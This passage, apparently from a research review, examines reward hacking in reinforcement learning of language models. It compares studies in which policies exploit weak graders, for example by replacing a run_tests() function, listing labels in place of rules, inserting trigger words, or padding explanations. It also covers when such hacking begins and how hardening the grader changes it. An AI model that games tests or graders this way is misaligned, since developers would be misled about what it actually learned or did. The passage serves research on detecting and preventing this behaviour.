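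Two other results suggest that this explanation is incomplete. A policy trained against the strong grader should also run out of easy gains, but its exploitation rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Mahmoud and colleagues also tested the medical models on HealthBench, a separate benchmark. The model trained against the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained against the strong grader kept improving until the last checkpoint.

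The training reward did not show this decline. In all four main runs, it peaked no more than one evaluation interval before the final checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that can be computed without the panel. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less probable the same policy found those answers with the rubric hidden. A smaller difference means that the policy has learned more of the rubric. Within each run, this signal correlated closely with the panel's reward (between 0.91 and 0.97), and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. This result is compatible with Moya and colleagues' proof that the training record cannot reveal hacks, because the proof rules out a guarantee that holds for every possible standard of correctness, and the rubric's text contains information that the grader's verdicts lack.

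The flat exploitation rate under the strong grader also depends on what the gold measure covers. The panel applied the same rubrics as the grader, so it could not penalise faults the rubrics omitted. Strong judges preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's when they did not. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. This fits Wang and Huang's argument that effort moves from ungraded aspects of quality to graded ones, and it happened even though the grader applied its rubrics well.

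### Runs in which hacking levels off

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, built a coding environment with one deliberate loophole. The policy, Qwen3-4B, solves problems from the programming site LeetCode. The loophole, as in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, is that the policy can replace the function that runs the tests, here called run_tests(), with its own version. Even an empty function lets a wrong solution pass, and the hack earns exactly as much reward as a correct solution.

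Wong and colleagues counted a run as hacking once its hacks outnumbered its correct responses. On their standard set of problems, where the model initially scored 20%, all ten runs hacked. On an easier set of the same size, where it initially scored 49%, only six of the ten did, and hacking took hold about 70 steps later on average.

Wong and colleagues extended all ten runs on the easier set from 400 to 800 steps to check whether the other four had just been slow. The hack rate on test problems barely changed in any run.

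This plateau combines two groups of runs. In six, the hack was already common by step 400 and stayed common. In the other four, hacking did not become common even though the grader remained exploitable for another 102,400 rollouts per run (400 steps of 256). Only these four runs are evidence that training can continue with an exploitable grader without hacking becoming common, and four is a small sample. If each had had a 50% chance of hacking becoming common in the second half, there would still have been about a 6% chance of it happening in none of them.

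Problem difficulty probably matters because GRPO reinforces a hack less when other rollouts in its group pass honestly. On easy problems, honest passes become more common as the policy improves, so a run that gets through the early steps without hacking may become less likely to start. A developer who keeps replacing solved problems with harder ones would lose this protection. All the runs on the standard set had hacked by step 400, and Wong and colleagues did not extend them.

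### Why hacking can start late and spread quickly

In the coding environment, a run can go for many steps with almost no hacking before the hack rate climbs sharply. Part of the delay is the time the policy takes to find a hole in the grader by chance. The rest arises because a language model computes its probabilities from exponentials, so steady pressure towards a behaviour adds a roughly constant amount at each step to its log-odds, log(h / (1 − h)), where h is the hack rate.

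Suppose a policy hacks once in 10,000 attempts, and each step adds 0.05 to the log-odds.

| Step | Hack rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% |
| 80 | 0.5% |
| 93 | 1% |
| 150 | 15% |
| 185 | 51% |
| 250 | 96% |

The pressure to hack is the same at every step, but a run that ended at step 80 would show almost no hacking. Moya and colleagues tested each final model on 128 responses, and a test of that size at step 80 would find no hacks about half the time. In real training the pressure varies, and it can reverse if correct responses improve fast enough. A flat curve may therefore come from a run that would never hack or from one that ended too soon to show it.

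Wong and colleagues observed the discovery of hacks separately from their spread. In one experiment, they gave partial reward for passing some of the tests. The first hacks appeared no later than before, but they received smaller advantages and took longer to spread. The overall delay was small and not statistically significant.

Other hacks grow gradually from a visible starting level. In Wong and colleagues' medical chat environment, the policy earned half the reward for agreeing with a patient's wrong suggestion. The untrained model already did this some of the time, and training made it more common. Regular checks would catch a hack like this much earlier than one that starts at one in 10,000.

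In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) tried to predict the onset of hacking before a run begins. They define onset as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts hack. Their data come from 325 runs of 0.6B and 4B models on LeetCode problems. Most runs used the run_tests() hole, and the rest used an environment where a program could pass by hard-coding the examples from the prompt. Their definition of a hack is broad and includes some correct programs that also replace the tests with weaker ones.

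Deng and colleagues found that policies that hacked more before training sometimes took much longer to reach onset than policies that hacked less. They also found that repeated runs of the same recipe (the starting model, task order and training settings) reached onset at different times. They therefore built a simulator that predicts a range of onset times for each recipe.

1. The starting model attempts every task many times. This gives each task three probabilities, for a correct response, a hack and anything else.
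2. At each simulated step, the simulator draws random outcomes for the scheduled tasks from these probabilities.
3. It updates the probabilities of all tasks by the rule new ∝ α × old + β. The factor α strengthens or weakens what the policy already tends to do on a task, and β adds new tendencies, including hacks that spread from other tasks. Both depend on the outcomes just drawn.
4. It repeats this to the end of the run, and simulates 100 runs per recipe.

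Deng and colleagues fitted α and β to ten real runs of the 0.6B model, then predicted the onset for eight recipes with the 4B model. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average. Five real runs of the same recipe gave an average error of 23.5%, because onset varies between repetitions. The simulator also ranked the recipes by onset better than the five real runs did, with a correlation of 0.85 compared with 0.67.

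When a run never reaches onset, Deng and colleagues record its last step as the onset. For the recipe with the lowest learning rate, the error was exactly zero, probably because neither the real runs nor the simulated ones typically reached onset. Without that recipe, the average error was about 12.9%. The scoring rule also treats a run that would never hack the same as one that has not hacked yet.

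Deng and colleagues used the simulator to choose four task orderings, which delayed the onset of hacking by an average of 96.6% compared with four standard orderings. Hacking started earlier when easy problems came first than it did under many of the alternatives. This need not contradict Wong and colleagues' finding of less hacking with easier problems, because an easy-first order only moves the hard problems to the end. Deng and colleagues suggest that once training reaches the hard problems, correct responses are too rare to compete with hacks the policy has already found.

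These predictions apply to the environment that supplied the reference runs. If longer training made a new loophole reachable, a simulator fitted to runs that never exploited it would have no basis for predicting how its use would spread. A 50% threshold is also late for a developer who wants to keep the hack rate under 1%. In the invented example above, the hack rate passes 1% at step 93, about half the number of steps it takes to pass 50%.

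### More rollouts per task

Deng and colleagues also found that raising the number of rollouts per task from 16 to 32 or 64 can make reward hacking start earlier. With more attempts, a rare hack is more likely to appear and earn reward.

By a rough calculation, using more rollouts per group could strengthen the push towards hacking. Suppose each rollout hacks with a small probability h and nothing else on the task passes. In a group of G rollouts, a lone hack has an advantage of √(G − 1), or about 3.9 for 16 rollouts and 7.9 for 64. The group contains a hack with probability about G × h, and averaging the update over the group divides the hack's influence by G, so the expected push towards hacking is about h√(G − 1) per step. Quadrupling the group size roughly doubles this push. When a steady share of the other rollouts also passes, the hack's advantage hardly depends on G, and most of this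 effect disappears.

Whether onset comes earlier thus depends on whether one measures training in steps or in RL compute. If a run with 16 tasks per step used 64 rollouts per task instead of 16, and onset moved from step 200 to step 100, onset would come after 102,400 rollouts instead of 51,200, which is later in RL compute. The strong claims of both accounts concern RL compute, so a plot against steps alone can mislead.

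### Larger models

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared four sizes of one model that handles both images and text. The model was shown an image with a question, and had to answer if the question was harmless and refuse if it was risky. One reward scored only the outcome's form and strongly favoured refusal. A better reward also matched keywords against a reference answer. The table gives the share of responses that a much larger model classified as hacks.

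| Model size | Outcome-only reward | Reward that checks the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2B | 42.6% | 25.5% |
| 4B | 33.2% | 16.6% |
| 8B | 19.1% | 14.5% |
| 32B | 18.3% | 11.9% |

Larger models hacked less under both rewards, but with the outcome-only reward, nearly all of the improvement came by 8B. Increasing the model size from 8B to 32B reduced hacking by only another 0.8 points. Even at 32B, the judge rated 54.9% of the responses as worse than those of the same model before reinforcement learning.

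Some of these failures may have existed before training, and larger models may have started with fewer. Yao and colleagues therefore looked separately at the responses that earned more reward than the original model's. At both 2B and 32B, hacks were more common among these higher-reward responses than among all responses, so training did reinforce hacks.

Whether larger models hacked less also depended on the algorithm. In a stress test, Yao and colleagues gave a large reward for one exact refusal phrase and a penalty for everything else. As model size increased from 2B to 8B parameters, the hack rate under GRPO stayed between 48% and 53%. Under DAPO, a variant of GRPO, it fell from 67.2% to 45.5%. Under RLOO, a related algorithm, it stayed at 67% to 68%.

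Mahmoud and colleagues found no such benefit with the weak medical grader, where exploitation rose by about the same amount at 7B, 14B and 32B. One study measures a share of newly credited criteria and the other a share of all responses, so their figures are not directly comparable. Together, the studies give no basis for assuming that larger models will either stop hacking or hack more.

### What this means for the strong claims

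These runs contradict a simple version of the structural account, in which more training against any imperfect grader leads to more hacking. Four coding runs continued to step 800 with a hole open, and the strong rubric grader produced no upward trend despite its errors. Both results are compatible with the strong structural claim, which concerns what happens after repairs and at much larger scales. The 800-step runs used 204,800 rollouts each, about one twenty-sixth as many as the run that produced DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Deng and colleagues collected more than 19.3 million rollouts, but across 325 runs, an average of about 59,000 each. Their detectors also covered only hacks that exploit the planted holes.

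The coding environment is a good example of what the fixable account describes. It has one known fault, and protecting a single function from replacement would remove it. The experimenters chose a fault they could detect reliably, so the environment is weak evidence about graders with many faults.

The rubric runs are harder to classify. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 cases in which the grader wrongly gave credit. The grader had accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion (36.0%), inferred something the answer didn't state (34.6%), or accepted a loosely related point (29.4%). These proportions barely changed during training, which counts against the structural idea that longer training keeps finding new kinds of flaws in the grader. But the strong grader made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions, about one seventh as often. It reduced the problem without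 removing any of its causes, and it cost substantially more to run.

The strong fixable claim holds only if the remaining error is negligible or takes little effort to reduce further as training grows. With the strong grader, the panel still rejected between 15% and 28% of new credits, and judges without rubrics still preferred the original model. But the exploitation rate did not grow with training over the range tested, so a developer using this grader would not have faced a rising trend there. Because the experiment never changes the grader during training, it can't show how much more hardening would bring the false credits under a fixed limit, or whether that amount would rise in a longer run.

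## What happens when graders are hardened and compute stays the same?

The complementary experiment fixes the amount of training and changes the grader. An experimenter trains two copies of one model on the same tasks, with the same settings, random seeds and number of steps, but rewards one copy using a weak grader and the other using a hardened one. Repeating this pair of runs with several seeds shows how much the results vary by chance. If the results under the two graders differ by more than that, the grader is the cause.

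### Why an audit of the tests is not enough

An audit can measure, without training a model, how often a grader accepts wrong work. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) examined 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports from open-source software. Each task comes with tests and a reference fix. Rajan asked a language model for patches that would pass the tests without fixing the bug, ran them, and compared their behaviour with the reference fix's. One patch set the required encryption variables only for the exact file names in the test.

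On 22.4% of the tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 found a patch that passed the tests but behaved differently from the reference fix. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 found one on 57.8%, averaged over three runs. Both models faced the same tests, so a single figure for how sound the tests are against deliberate search means little unless it is reported with the model that did the searching.

Ordinary attempts to fix bugs exploit the tests far less often. Rajan also checked 873 test-passing patches from a public training set, all different from the reference fix. A language model reviewed them and classified 6.9% as wrong.

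These figures don't measure what a policy learns from such tests. According to the June 2026 version of the audit, as quoted by Zhang, the missing experiment is "training on fixed-versus-untouched broken tasks at fixed compute".

That experiment needs a grader that is harder to exploit, but attempts to repair graders often fail. When a language model wrote new tests to block the exploits, 61.9% of those tests rejected the reference fix. A language-model judge classified seven exploitable tasks as repaired, but Rajan ran the new tests and found that only one of the seven had been repaired.

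### Training on weak and strong tests for the same problems

Zhang's July 2026 study is a version of the missing experiment. Programs earned reward in the weak arm by passing the original MBPP tests, and in the hardened arm by passing the larger suite of extra tests from MBPP+, an extended version of MBPP. Zhang preregistered the main comparisons, fixing them in writing before the data existed.

The three models, each from a different family, were Qwen2.5-Coder (1.5 billion parameters), DeepSeek-Coder (1.3 billion) and Llama 3.2 (1 billion). Each trained for 400 steps on 250 tasks, with five seeds per arm. Zhang then scored both arms on 292 tasks not used in training: 128 from MBPP and 164 from HumanEval+, another set of short Python problems.

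The weak tests inflated the reward but barely changed what the Qwen model learned. Its training reward was 8.37 points higher with the weak tests than with the hardened ones, but on the held-out tasks the hardened arm scored only 0.20 points higher. Zhang had decided in advance to treat a loss below 1.5 points as negligible, and the one-sided 95% upper bound on the loss was 0.75 points. The other two models also stayed within the margin overall, although for Llama the bound exceeded it on the MBPP tasks alone.

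The margin seems large compared with the gains from training. Both Qwen arms improved by only 2.3 to 2.9 points on held-out MBPP tasks and by 1.6 to 1.7 points on HumanEval+. A loss of 0.75 points would be between a quarter and a half of those gains. The experiment therefore rules out a large loss over 400 steps, but not a moderate one relative to what the model learned.

### Where the false positives were, and how many were real

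Before training, Zhang drew 16 programs per task from each starting model. A task's audit score was the share of the programs passing its original tests that failed the extra ones. This score predicted where false positives would occur during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80 for Qwen, 0.81 for DeepSeek and 0.70 for Llama. On the tasks that the Qwen audit flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the rest.

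The false positives were also concentrated in a few test suites. Repairing the worst 18 of the 250 suites would remove about half of the false positives, although some of the apparent errors on those tasks come from faults in the extra tests. This supports the fixable account, because a developer could find much of the problem before training and with little effort.

Zhang first planned to confirm which programs were wrong by checking samples by hand, but in a trial of 24 programs, eight verdicts depended on peculiarities of the tests. The final audit therefore covered all of the Qwen model's false positives. As Zhang excluded more cases in which the tests were at fault, the share confirmed as wrong fell from 68.84% to 59.91% and then to 47.57%. The 95% interval is wide, from 36.4% to 60.5%, because the errors cluster on a few tasks. The corresponding shares were 45.37% for DeepSeek and 62.78%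 for Llama, whose audit was the least thorough.

About 15% of the Qwen model's rewarded programs failed the extra tests, so roughly 7% of all its rewarded programs were confirmed wrong. That share of hacks is not negligible, but it did not grow noticeably over the 400 steps.

A control experiment suggests that rewarding these programs did so little harm because the weak tests mostly rewarded mistakes the models already made. Zhang identified 11 persistent errors, each with a characteristic wrong output, and sampled new programs from the models as they were before reinforcement learning. Among the samples that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones, nine of the 11 wrong outputs were at least as common as after training. Training also did not settle on one wrong program. For the most frequent error, all 55 confirmed cases were different programs, and a search for signs of deliberate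 test-gaming found none.

### Two test suites that barely overlap

Ideally, a hardened grader keeps every old test and adds new ones. Any program it accepts would then also pass the weak grader, and comparing the two arms would isolate the effect of the added tests. Zhang's hardened arm used only the extra tests, and the two suites share no tests on 313 of the 378 MBPP tasks. The hardened grader is therefore a replacement for the weak one, much stricter overall, but it may accept some programs that the weak one rejects.

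In the largest-number task, for example, a replacement suite might contain a hundred long lists, many with negative numbers, but no list with a single item. It would reject the loop that starts from 0, but it would accept a program that crashes on the list (7), which the original three tests would have rejected.

Across all the hardened runs, 987 of 70,431 rewarded programs (1.40%) passed the extra tests but failed the original ones. This is the study's closest measure of displacement, and it is small compared with the roughly 15% of errors in the opposite direction. For short Python problems, it gives little support to the structural account's prediction that displacement undoes much of the gain from a repair. But the figure cannot include wrong programs that pass both suites, and a single total does not show whether such programs became more common during training.

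The choice of suites also affects the held-out comparison, because the extra tests scored both arms. Training on tests of this kind may teach a model their conventions, such as how to treat an empty input, which would favour the hardened arm. If the extra tests all miss the same kind of error, that error will go uncounted in both arms. Zhang rescored the DeepSeek and Llama models with both suites combined. Every arm lost between 0.2 and 0.9 points, and the loss differed between arms by at most about 0.1. Disagreement between the suites therefore cannot explain the small gap between arms, but errors that both suites miss could still hide a larger gap.

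### Doubling the number of steps

Because 400 steps is a short run, Zhang preregistered a continuation with fresh 800-step runs, covering both arms for DeepSeek and Llama with three seeds each. The main sign of growth would be a rising share of groups in which every passing program is a false positive.

That share stayed flat in both families, with average slopes within 0.01 points of zero per 100 steps. Zhang concludes that the data refute growth over runs of this length, but the Llama runs are much weaker evidence for this than the DeepSeek runs. The DeepSeek runs had an 80% chance of detecting a slope of 0.43 points per 100 steps, or about 3.4 points over the whole run. The Llama runs had the same chance only for a slope of 1.0 point per 100 steps, and had roughly a 63% chance of missing a rise of about four points over the run.

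The hack rate can also rise while the share stays flat, if the model passes more tests overall. One of two estimates for Llama showed such a rise, about 0.16 points per 100 steps, mostly early in training. The continuation reused the same 250 tasks, so it could not show whether new tasks would have brought new errors.

### A shortcut that works on every task

In April 2026, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues found that changing the grader had a much larger effect. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, they trained models on puzzles that describe several trains, label each one eastbound or westbound, and ask for a rule that explains the labels. Suppose train 0 has a red car and goes east, while train 1 has a blue car and goes west. A good answer is "a train goes east if it has a red car". A shortcut is to list the labels, as in "train 0 goes east, train 1 goes west".

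A grader that checks only whether the answer yields the right labels accepts both the rule about red cars and the list of individual trains. The hardened grader renames the trains and cars, then applies the same answer to the renamed puzzle. The rule still works, but the list fails because it refers to train 0, and no train has that name anymore.

Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model for about 500 steps, one with each grader, and tracked the label score and the score on renamed puzzles in both runs. With the label-only grader, the two scores rose together until about step 250. Then the label score kept rising while the score on renamed puzzles levelled off. By the end, the difference was about 3.5 points on a scale of 10. With the renaming grader, the difference stayed near zero throughout.

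This is clear evidence that a weak grader can induce a shortcut and that a check that takes little compute can remove the incentive for it. But the experiment had only one run per arm and measured the hardened arm's success by that arm's own reward, so a different shortcut could have gone unnoticed. For example, renaming leaves colours and lengths unchanged, so a long rule that described each eastbound train by its particular combination of cars would pass both checks unless the grader also limited rule length.

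The contrast with the MBPP result probably has to do with how widely each hack applies. A wrong program that passes the weak tests for one MBPP task is useless on other tasks. Listing the labels works on every puzzle, so rewarding it on one puzzle makes it more likely on all the others.

Task difficulty may matter too. When Helff and colleagues tested finished models, 458 of the 498 shortcuts came from the harder half of the difficulty levels, where correct rules are hard to find. They also found 13 shortcuts in 1,000 answers from Olmo 3.1 32B and none from Olmo 3 32B, which had less reinforcement learning. The number is small, but the difference is consistent with a hack that appears late in training.

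### Random errors partly cancel

If hardening means lowering a grader's error rate, a natural test is to add errors at controlled rates. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, did this for Qwen3 8B on MBPP. In their main experiment, they reversed the test results for a whole group of rollouts with a fixed probability, making a new random draw each time. They then scored the trained models on 90 validation problems using the correct test results.

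Training without noise reached a score of 0.890. The average score stayed within one point (0.01) of this at every noise rate tested up to 20%, was two points lower at 30%, and dropped substantially from 40%. Both Zhang and *Checking the Checkers* cite the study as evidence that training tolerates up to 15% noise. Plesner and colleagues themselves claim no general threshold, because their uncertainty is wider than the differences they report. At 20% noise, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

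The way GRPO computes advantages explains much of this tolerance. Reversing the results for a whole group turns every advantage A into −A. If 20% of groups are reversed, the average advantage is 0.8A − 0.2A = 0.6A, which is smaller than A but has the same sign.

The same rate of noise does more damage when it affects individual rollouts than when it affects whole groups. At 10%, reversing individual rollouts gave a best score of 0.864, compared with 0.891 for whole groups and 0.900 for clean training. These figures come from only two, six and four seeds, respectively.

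For example, all eight programs in a group may fail every test. If the noise reverses the results of the whole group together, the programs still tie, and the policy learns nothing from them. If it reverses each program's result independently with 10% probability, there is a 57% chance that at least one wrong program passes. When exactly one does, GRPO reinforces it strongly, as it would a rare hack.

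Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with a language model that read each program and predicted which tests it would pass. With a judge of 30 billion parameters, the validation score peaked at 0.871. With a judge of 4 billion, it peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the reward from the judge kept rising. A developer might well harden a grader by switching to a larger judge, and here that recovered most of the loss. But each judge had only one run, and the two differ in the kind of mistakes they make as well as the number.

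### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

A policy cannot learn to exploit flipped verdicts, because nothing it writes makes a flip more likely. The experiments in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* use grading errors that do depend on the response. The tasks are sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, so an exact check is always available as a gold measure. The experiments train Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B for up to 500 steps.

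*Checking the Checkers* reports an experiment in which the grader accepted any response that contained a particular word. A clean grader led to 85.6% correct answers. With the flawed grader, accuracy levelled off at 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and fell to 0.6% when it was "python".

The two words differ in how they affect the rest of the response. A response that opens with "Certainly" can still do the sum correctly, but with "python", the model learned to write code it couldn't run and then invent the output.

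*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* captures this with a measure called conditional advantage. It is the average advantage that responses containing the trigger would have received from a perfect grader:

C(t) = the mean of A*(y) over all responses y that contain trigger t.

Suppose half the responses in a group are correct, so each correct response has a true advantage of +1 and each wrong one has −1. If the trigger appears in three correct responses and one wrong one, its conditional advantage is the average of those four values, +0.5. When a trigger was common at the start, training tended to plateau if the conditional advantage was positive and collapse if it was negative. Rare triggers with a negative conditional advantage faded during training.

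Another experiment shows that partly fixing a grader can make matters worse. A lenient grader accepted any answer within a set percentage of the correct one, above or below. The researchers then changed it to accept near misses on one side only. The tightened grader accepted strictly fewer wrong answers, but training against it ended with lower true accuracy, especially for OLMo.

A plausible reason is that the one-sided error moves the safest target away from the correct answer. If the correct answer is 100 and the grader accepts anything from 90 to 110, aiming for 100 leaves the most room for error. If it accepts only 100 to 110, aiming for 105 is safer, so the policy learns to overshoot. The second grader is harder than the first by the usual measure, error rate, but it trains the policy to give less accurate answers.

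In the same study, most of the runs that had levelled off recovered when an exact grader replaced the faulty one at every tenth step. The "python" runs needed the exact grader at every second step to avoid collapse. The trigger usually survived, because the model learned to include it alongside correct working. This remedy largely worked by the gold measure, although counting triggers alone would suggest that it had failed.

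### Can an audit predict the damage?

If the error rate is a poor guide, a developer needs another way to compare graders before training. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) looked for one in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, using tasks where the true reward can always be computed. In each task, an access rule allows or blocks a request based on ten features, such as the user's role, and the model has to explain the decision by citing the features behind it. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a program can work out exactly which features mattered. An explanation gets the highest true score when it cites all the features it needs and no others.

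They trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps with the exact grader and with seven kinds of flawed grader. The model's true score was 0.731 before training. Where two figures appear together, each comes from a different seed.

| Grader | True score after training |
|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Checks only that the decision is right | 0.714 |
| Checks that the cited features are enough to fix the decision | 0.667, 0.639 |
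| Checks that no needed feature is missing | 0.692 |
| Misreads each feature with 5% probability | 0.821 |
| Misreads each feature with 15% probability | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Misreads each feature with 30% probability | 0.641 |
| Confuses certain similar features | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Lacks one of the access rules | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language model reads the explanation | 0.865 |

The scores fell for different reasons. Two graders did not penalise irrelevant features, so the policy padded its explanations. In one run, where the grader checked only whether the cited features were enough, explanations grew from about five features to nearly nine. When the grader checked only the decision, almost every response earned full reward, so 137 of the 150 steps provided no learning signal. The grader that lacked a rule gave misleading scores but mostly ranked explanations in the right order, and training against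 it did no measurable harm.

The noise results also show that the same error rate can mean very different amounts of noise. A 15% chance of misreading each of ten features affects about 80% of explanations. That is far more noise than in Plesner and colleagues' experiment, where each group as a whole has a single 15% chance of being reversed.

Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues measured each grader's selection error, the probability that it prefers the worse of two explanations, with a tie counting as half. It was 0.504 for the grader that checked only the decision, which is no better than a coin toss, and 0.208 for the one that checked whether the cited features were enough. For the grader that confused similar features, it was only 0.030. They then fitted a simple rule:

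damage ≈ β × s × u,

where damage is the true score lost relative to exact grading, s is the selection error, and u is the fraction of steps with any learning signal. The coefficient β was 1.81 for graders that overrate explanations and 0.77 for those that underrate them. If s is 0.2 and u is 0.6, the predicted damage is about 0.22 for an overrating grader and 0.09 for an underrating one. Overrating does more harm, on their explanation, because it gives the policy something to aim for, while underrating mostly wastes good responses.

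The direction of these effects replicated better than their size. On a second software implementation, the grader that encouraged padding lowered the true score in all ten runs, but by 0.017 to 0.096 instead of about 0.22. Arunkumar and colleagues tested several explanations for the smaller drop, but none accounted for it.

The audit is encouraging for the fixable account because it can tell a dangerous grader from a merely inaccurate one without a training run. But it has a limit that matters for the structural account. The audit detected padding because its designers included padded explanations in the test cases. A flaw in the grader that nobody thinks to test for adds nothing to the selection error, however much damage it would do in a long training run.

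### The objection that a closed hole proves nothing

When a hardened grader stops a hack, the result may be true by construction. Once the tests for the largest-number task include the list (−5, −2), the loop that starts from 0 fails them, so the rate of that hack is zero by definition and no training is needed to show it. A structural account of hacking is consistent with this result.

Experiments can also measure performance on a gold measure, which shows whether the policy learned the task better once the hack stopped earning reward, and displacement to a different kind of wrong work that the hardened grader accepts. For both purposes, the gold measure has to differ from the hardened grader, or it will miss whatever that grader misses. The five training studies above meet these conditions to different degrees.

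| Study | Performance on a gold measure | Displacement |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang | On held-out tasks, with the same kind of tests as the hardened arm | In part, from rewarded programs that fail the original tests |
| Helff and colleagues | With the hardened arm's own reward | Not measured |
| Plesner and colleagues | On held-out problems, with the same kind of tests as clean training | Not measured |
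| *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* | With exact answers | Impossible under the exact grader |
| Arunkumar and colleagues | With an exact calculation | Impossible under the exact grader |

The studies with exact graders have the most reliable gold measures but provide the least evidence about displacement, because a perfect grader has no other flaw for a model to exploit. They show what a complete repair achieves, but developers can usually make only partial repairs.

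Two experiments from the previous section come closer to that situation, since separate models judged the results under both the weaker and the stronger grader. Mahmoud and colleagues' strong rubric grader and Yao and colleagues' answer-checking reward both reduced hacking, but a substantial amount remained. With the rubric grader, answers also got worse in ways the criteria did not cover, which is a form of displacement.

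None of these experiments repaired the errors that survived the first hardening and then retrained from the same starting model, so each compares only a few levels of hardening at one amount of compute. A second and third round of repair and retraining would show whether the remaining errors keep declining, as the fixable account predicts, or whether each round removes fewer than the one before.

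## Does training create the hacks or select ones the model already produces?

The experiments above vary the length of training and the quality of the grader, but most of them do not vary the starting model. Zhang's control suggests that the starting model matters a lot, because untrained models already made most of the persistent errors that training rewarded. If a policy inherits its hacks, a developer might remove them by cleaning the data used to train the model before reinforcement learning. The fixable account would then include a repair other than hardening. If optimisation produces the hacks, they will reappear even when reinforcement learning starts from a model trained on cleaned data.

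Showing that a hack was inherited from the starting model would not prove that it is fixable. Human programmers often make the mistake of starting a search for the largest number from 0, so it is probably common in the public code that language models learn from, and no filter could remove every trace of it. Every hack is also inherited in a trivial sense, because a language model gives some probability to every possible response. The practical questions are how often the starting model produces a given hack, and whether making it rarer prevents it from spreading during training or only delays it.

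### What pure selection would look like

For a single prompt, let π₀(y) be the starting model's probability of response y, π(y) the trained policy's probability, and r(y) the reward. Training with a penalty for leaving the starting model maximises

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π₀(y)),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one response to another cannot improve the total, so r(y) − β log(π(y) / π₀(y)) must have the same value for every response. It follows that

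π(y) = π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula multiplies all responses with the same reward by the same factor, so their relative odds stay as they were. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, take this known result as their baseline and describe such training as a filter. It raises the total probability of accepted responses but leaves the mixture among them unchanged.

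Suppose the starting model answers a prompt correctly with probability 0.30, hacks with probability 0.10, and gives a rejected response with probability 0.60. With β = 0.5, the formula multiplies the probabilities of the correct answer and the hack, which are both accepted, by e² ≈ 7.39, then rescales all three probabilities to sum to 1.

| | Correct | Hack | Rejected | Hack share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
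| Starting model | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 25% |
| Optimum with β = 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 25% |
| Limit as β approaches 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 25% |

The hack rate rises from 10% to 25%, even though training never favours the hack over the correct answer. A rising hack rate is therefore not evidence that optimisation has created new behaviour.

The hack share can also mislead if an experimenter pools rollouts from many tasks, so a fair test of inheritance has to compare hack shares task by task. Suppose the model passes an easy task 80% of the time with a hack share of 10%, and a hard task 20% of the time with a hack share of 50%. The pooled hack share is 18%. If training raises both pass rates to nearly 100% and leaves each task's hack share unchanged, the pooled share rises to 30%, because the hard task now supplies half of the passes. In Li and colleagues' environment, this effect alone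 would add 5.7 percentage points to the pooled share.

Real training is not a pure filter. Many implementations omit the penalty, and all of them take gradient steps instead of jumping to the optimum. For a single prompt with its own parameters, the log of the odds between two accepted responses changes in proportion to

(π₁ − π₂)(1 − V),

where V is the pass rate. In the example, the correct answer leads the hack by 0.20 and V is 0.40, so the correct answer gains ground. If the hack had started at 0.30 and the correct answer at 0.10, the hack would have gained at the same speed. This is the competition among accepted responses that Rad and colleagues' equations also produce, and it depends only on what the starting model does with that prompt.

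### How one task's errors spread to the others

A language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training it on one task changes its answers to others. Li and colleagues studied this in a setting small enough that they could calculate every probability exactly. A transformer with 101,706 parameters answers 64 multiplication problems, from 2 × 2 to 9 × 9, and each answer is one of 100 two-digit strings. For each problem, the grader accepts the correct answer and one wrong string.

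They varied how many problems share the same accepted wrong answer, from a different one for each problem to a single one, such as "97", for all 64. In both cases the grader accepts one of the 99 wrong answers to each problem, so its false-positive rate over all possible answers is the same.

Before reinforcement learning, the model learned from a target that included a 3% share of the accepted wrong answers. It started with an accuracy of 44.1% and a hack share of 0.128, averaged over problems. After 400 steps, the hack share was 0.025 and accuracy was 97.4% when each problem had its own wrong answer. When all the problems shared one wrong answer, the hack share was 0.160 and accuracy was 84.0%. A filter would have left the hack share at 0.128 in both cases.

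The rise from 0.128 to 0.160 is uncertain, because the ten runs ended between 0.02 and 0.56, with a median of 0.11. The difference between the two extremes is much more certain. Hacking increased with the number of problems sharing the wrong answer at every learning rate where training converged.

This happens because the model uses the same parameters for every problem, so an update on one problem changes its answers on the others. When the model answers 97 and the grader accepts it, the update makes 97 more likely on every problem. When the grader rejects it, 97 scores below average, and the update makes it less likely on every problem. Suppose the pass rate is 50% and the model answers 97 equally often on all 64 problems. The reward for 97 is then 0.5 above average where the grader accepts it and 0.5 below average where it doesn't. If the grader accepts 97 on 16 problems, the combined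 push is 16 × 0.5 − 48 × 0.5 = −16, and the hack becomes less common. If it accepts 97 on 48 problems, the push is +16, and the hack becomes more common.

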